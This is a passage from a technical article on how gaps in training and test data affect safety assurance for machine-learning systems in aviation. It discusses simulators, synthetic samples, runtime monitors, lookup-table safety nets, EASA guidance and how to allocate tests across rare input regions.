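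Those samples can improve the model long before there are enough of them to show that it is safe. To bring the harm down to 0.5, the chance of a harmful error must fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes 6,000 take-offs without a harmful error, or 60 years of flying. The developer can learn more from each flight by measuring the size of the error and comparing it with the spare runway. If errors have a standard deviation of 50 metres and the runway always has 250 metres to spare, only an error of at least five standard deviations does harm. But treating such errors as very rare assumes that large errors follow the same pattern as everyday ones, which a few hundred flights cannot confirm.

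Routine recording yields little data from the diversion airfield, where the airline makes about two take-offs a year. A test crew could make 20 in a few days, but they would all be in one week's weather and probably in one aircraft, so they would form a small cluster inside the gap.

### Simulating or generating data

A simulator can produce take-offs at any elevation and temperature in an afternoon, but a model trained on them may learn the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator assumes constant thrust, but the real engines lose 1 per cent of their thrust for each degree above a certain temperature. Ten degrees above that temperature, the simulated take-off run is about 150 metres too short. A model that reproduces it perfectly has the same error, and a test set from the same simulator will not reveal it.

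In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA uses the term *surrogate model* for a model that approximates a more detailed simulation. It asks the developer to establish how accurate the simulation is, and to identify and reduce the uncertainty the surrogate adds. For the take-off model, the developer could compare the simulator with real flights at sea level in summer and at the high airport in winter. Agreement in both cases would not show that the simulator is accurate when heat and altitude combine, so she also needs at least a few real warm-weather take-offs from the high airport.

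Developers can also generate new samples from existing records, often by interpolation. Camilo da Silva and colleagues counted how many generated samples broke the rules of each dataset. With the worst method, a variant of the widely used SMOTE, 49.7 per cent of samples broke the rules for a breast cancer dataset and 25.3 per cent did for a diabetes dataset.

A method can improve test scores and still produce such samples. Another variant broke the rules in 4.8 per cent of its breast cancer samples, yet it was one of only three methods that kept classification scores above the baseline however much data they added. Plain SMOTE produced almost no violations, but this is weak evidence of feasibility where the rules only set ranges for single values. Interpolating between two values within a range always gives another value within it. The infeasible pressure of 739 hPa at 10,000 feet would also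 pass such a check, because the pressure and altitude are each within range.

Camilo da Silva and colleagues' own method learns rules from the data and searches for new samples that obey them. Its samples broke no rules, but it took about 30 minutes on average, compared with at most about five seconds for the other methods. Samples generated this way can rebalance a dataset within the region it already covers, but they are not evidence about unsampled regions, because the rules come from records that never reach those regions.

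### Narrowing the operational design domain

A developer can also declare that the model is not meant for use in the gap. This suits El Alto, where crews have printed tables and the airline needs few take-offs. It would also work for the warm days at the high airport, but crews would then have to look up the distance in the tables for 1,000 of every million take-offs. If they make a harmful mistake once in 10,000 uses, that adds up to 0.1 harmful mistakes per million take-offs, compared with 10 for the model.

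The system can still receive inputs from outside the smaller ODD, so something must detect when the aircraft is outside it and hand over to the other method. Otherwise, narrowing the ODD improves only the coverage figure. Narrowing also defeats its purpose if it excludes the situations in which people need the system, such as close encounters for a collision avoidance system.

### Rejecting inputs in service

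A *runtime monitor* can enforce the limits. For the take-off model, one rule that checks both inputs together is enough: the system gives no answer when the airfield is above 4,000 feet and the temperature is above 20 °C. The rule still fails if a unit error turns 30 °C into −1 °C.

Gaps in camera data are harder to describe in a rule. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors in sequence on their runway detector:

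- An ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach cone, using data from other sensors.
- An *out-of-distribution* monitor measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges, and rejects the picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- An *out-of-model-scope* monitor looks at values inside the network. During development it stores the ranges of those values for correct detections, in several groups, and in service it rejects a detection whose values fall outside all of them.

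They counted the detector as wrong on a picture if it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or placed its outline too inaccurately. The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways it had not seen before. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Monitors | Wrong pictures rejected (% of all) | Correct pictures rejected (% of all) | Error rate among accepted pictures |
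|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors together reject about half of the detector's errors. But they also reject 41 per cent of all pictures, and rejecting that many at random would remove 41 per cent of the errors. The detector is therefore only slightly more reliable on the pictures that pass than on the full set. The out-of-model-scope monitor removes the most errors relative to the number of pictures it rejects, and adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two does not improve the result in the last column. The ODD monitor, however, is meant to enforce an agreed limit, whether or not the detector would have been right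 beyond it.

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected many more pictures when they had artificial fog, blur or noise. In the thickest fog it rejected nearly all of the detector's errors, but also 94 per cent of the pictures that the detector got right, so in practice it switched the system off. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare.

However, the monitor missed some disturbances. A medium level of "frosted" blur raised the detector's error rate from 20.2 to 38.6 per cent, but the monitor rejected 19.4 per cent of the pictures, barely more than the 19.1 per cent it rejected without blur. Under the heaviest noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. A developer who relies on a monitor to cover a gap therefore needs to test it on examples from that gap. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject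 too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

### Lookup tables and safety nets

A table can correct a network's errors if the right answer is already known for every input on a grid. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems for VerticalCAS and for HorizontalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to turn left or right. Both have an original table that lists the correct advice for each grid point. Christensen and colleagues trained networks on all the grid points, compared every output with the table and stored the correct advice for each point where the network was wrong. In service, the system moves each input to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the store, the system returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs the network.

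| System | Networks | Grid points | Points the networks get right | Networks | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the right advice at every grid point, no matter how poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the store larger. Computing an answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system needs only one per second.

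Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the full ACAS X system would need. A fairer comparison is with a table for the same grid. Storing one byte of advice per grid point, in a fixed order, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS. Both plain tables would be smaller than the safety nets and give identical answers. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format might reduce the VerticalCAS net to about 20 MiB, but packing two pieces of advice into each byte would reduce the plain table to about 17 MiB. The network may save memory at full scale, where they estimate 1.2 billion grid points for each part of ACAS Xu, but nobody has yet built a safety net of that size.

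The guarantee also covers only the grid points. VerticalCAS has grid points at relative altitudes of 1,000 and 1,250 feet, so an aircraft at 1,120 feet gets the advice for 1,000 feet. The 120-foot difference is larger than the 100 feet that Stefani and colleagues use to define a conflict. The original systems interpolated between grid points instead. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu used formal proofs to check the network over whole boxes of inputs rather than single points, but only for zero time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

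HorizontalCAS has a larger gap outside its grid. It assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. A safety net suits a small set of inputs with known answers, but it cannot help a runway detector because nobody can list every possible image.

### What an assessor asks for

EASA's W-shaped development process for machine learning adds data and training steps to the usual V-shaped process of design and testing. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe its closing step as an independent check that developers used the data correctly and that the data meet the requirements for completeness and representativeness. They also say that any performance guarantee requires the inputs in service to fit the distribution identified during development.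 A gap that the developer left open weakens that guarantee unless something detects inputs that fall in the gap.

In EASA's second issue, objectives DM-08, on data management, and LM-16, on the learning process, bear directly on gaps. EASA describes both as "verification of verification", so their purpose is to establish whether the developer's own checks were sufficient. To judge this for a gap, the assessor needs more than a coverage percentage. She also needs to see how the developer chose the inputs and bin sizes, which combinations the developer excluded as impossible, and who independently confirmed those exclusions.

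Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net automatically meets LM-16 and several related objectives, because the developer has compared every grid point with the specification. This argument holds for the discretised ODD, but an assessor would still have to ask about inputs between the grid points and about the fixed speeds.

Formal methods, which prove mathematical properties of software, can establish some properties of a model even in a region without samples. EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace explored them in the 2023 report *ForMuLA*. For the take-off model, a tool might prove that a hotter day never gives a shorter predicted run anywhere in the ODD. Such a proof would rule out some absurd outputs, but the additive take-off model would have this property despite its error on warm days at the high airport.

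The corresponding document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. It extends the car industry's safety standards to AI and covers the datasets as well as the model. A car maker therefore also has to explain gaps in its data when it argues that a vehicle is safe.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for a first discussion with a developer. They include where the intended operational domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones. EASA wants the effort to match the risk. In the four-gap example, the warm days and the block that keeps the model from being used at El Alto would deserve most of an assessor's time.

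### Where the rules stand

As of October 2026, much of this is still guidance or proposal. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reports that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's paper for the September conference does not list the second notice among recent work.

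EASA released the proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue renumbers the objectives, so a developer who cites DM-08 or LM-16 should specify the issue.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working since 2019 on industry's own standard, ED-324, which is called ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August of that year, gives a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has listed 31 December 2026. Christensen and colleagues, whose paper appeared after EASA's June release, still describe the standard as forthcoming.

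### Every combination, or the likely ones

Engineers disagree about how to spread their effort over the remaining combinations. Some would sample every feasible one, however unlikely, as the strict criterion in the VerticalCAS coverage study requires. Accidents often start from states that normal operation avoids, and sampling every feasible combination means developers do not have to rely on estimates of how rare those states are, which can be wrong or go out of date.

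The opposing position is to allocate samples by how often each combination occurs in service. Leaving out a combination that never occurs does no harm, and testing it uses up tests that could be run elsewhere. Covering every combination also becomes impossible with many inputs, and one sample of each provides little information about any of them.

A simple calculation suggests a compromise. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 tests across two regions, one that receives 99.9 per cent of inputs and one that receives 0.1 per cent. If all n tests in a region succeed, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/n on the chance of error there. Weighting each region's limit by its share of inputs and adding the two gives a planning figure for the whole system.

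| Allocation | Tests in common region | Tests in rare region | Weighted limit, errors per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency | 99,900 | 100 | 60 |
| Equal | 50,000 | 50,000 | 60 |
| By square root of frequency | 96,900 | 3,100 | 32 |

Equal and frequency-based allocation leave the same total. If a region has a share w of inputs and gets n tests, it adds 3w/n to the total, and one more test lowers that term by about 3w/n². The total is smallest when this reduction is the same in every region, which makes n proportional to the square root of w. If errors differ in severity, w becomes frequency times severity. If errors in the rare region are 100 times as severe, that region's share rises to about 24,000 tests.

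If the developer wrongly estimates a region's frequency as zero, the formula would give that region no tests. She can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of samples in every feasible combination of values and allocating the rest by the square root. For the 76,416 combinations left in the VerticalCAS study, a minimum of one sample each is easy to meet. With ten inputs, covering every combination would be impractical, and the developer would have to limit the minimum to every pair of values and the combinations she knows to be dangerous.

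### Justifying a gap that stays open

Leaving a gap open is reasonable when the expected harm is below the limit and filling it would cost more than it is worth, as with the diversion airfield. The justification has to give another engineer enough detail to check the reasoning and notice when it no longer holds. The figures below are again illustrative.

| Item | Entry for the diversion airfield |
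|---|---|
| Boundary | Elevations from 4,000 to 8,000 feet, at all temperatures in the ODD; no samples |
| Cause | The airline has no scheduled flights in this band, and crews use the one airfield there only for diversions |
| Exposure | 10 take-offs in 500,000 over five years, or 20 per million; 95 per cent upper bound 34 per million |
| Error | 1 in 1,000, from the limit on how sharply the take-off run can curve between 4,000 and 8,000 feet, and the spare runway |
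| Severity | 5, because of the ravine |
| Harm | 0.1 per million take-offs, or 0.17 at the upper bound for exposure; limit 0.5 |
| Alternatives | Test flights would cost too much for the gain; simulated take-offs agree with the model but share its assumption about thrust |
| Safeguard | Crews compare the prediction with the printed tables |
| Responsibility | A named engineer reviews the entry every year |

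The airline can use the same figures to set a condition for reopening the decision. With an error chance of 1 in 1,000 and a severity of 5, the harm reaches the limit at 100 take-offs in the gap per million, or 10 a year for this airline. Crews normally make about two a year, so reopening the decision at five would give early warning. The airline should also reopen it if a prediction differs from the printed tables by more than an agreed distance, even if the take-off ends safely.

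The entry for an impossible region should name the physical law or equipment limit that keeps inputs out and the faults that could still produce a reading there. The entry should be reopened if a new type of sensor is introduced, if even one reading from the region can't be explained, or if an upgrade raises the equipment limit named in the entry.

EASA's second issue sets out which objectives apply again after each kind of change to the product. A new installation, such as a different aircraft, can move the boundaries of the ODD, so the developer must review them and collect data where they have moved. For a new application, almost all the objectives apply again. If only the development tools or the computer in the aircraft change, EASA expects no change to the ODD and no new data collection, although DM-08 and LM-16 still apply.

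An open gap needs more care after a change of development tools than this list might suggest, because retraining on the same data can change the model's predictions in a void, where no sample constrains them, even if its test accuracy stays the same. The boundary, cause and exposure in the entry remain valid after retraining, but the engineer has to estimate the error again.
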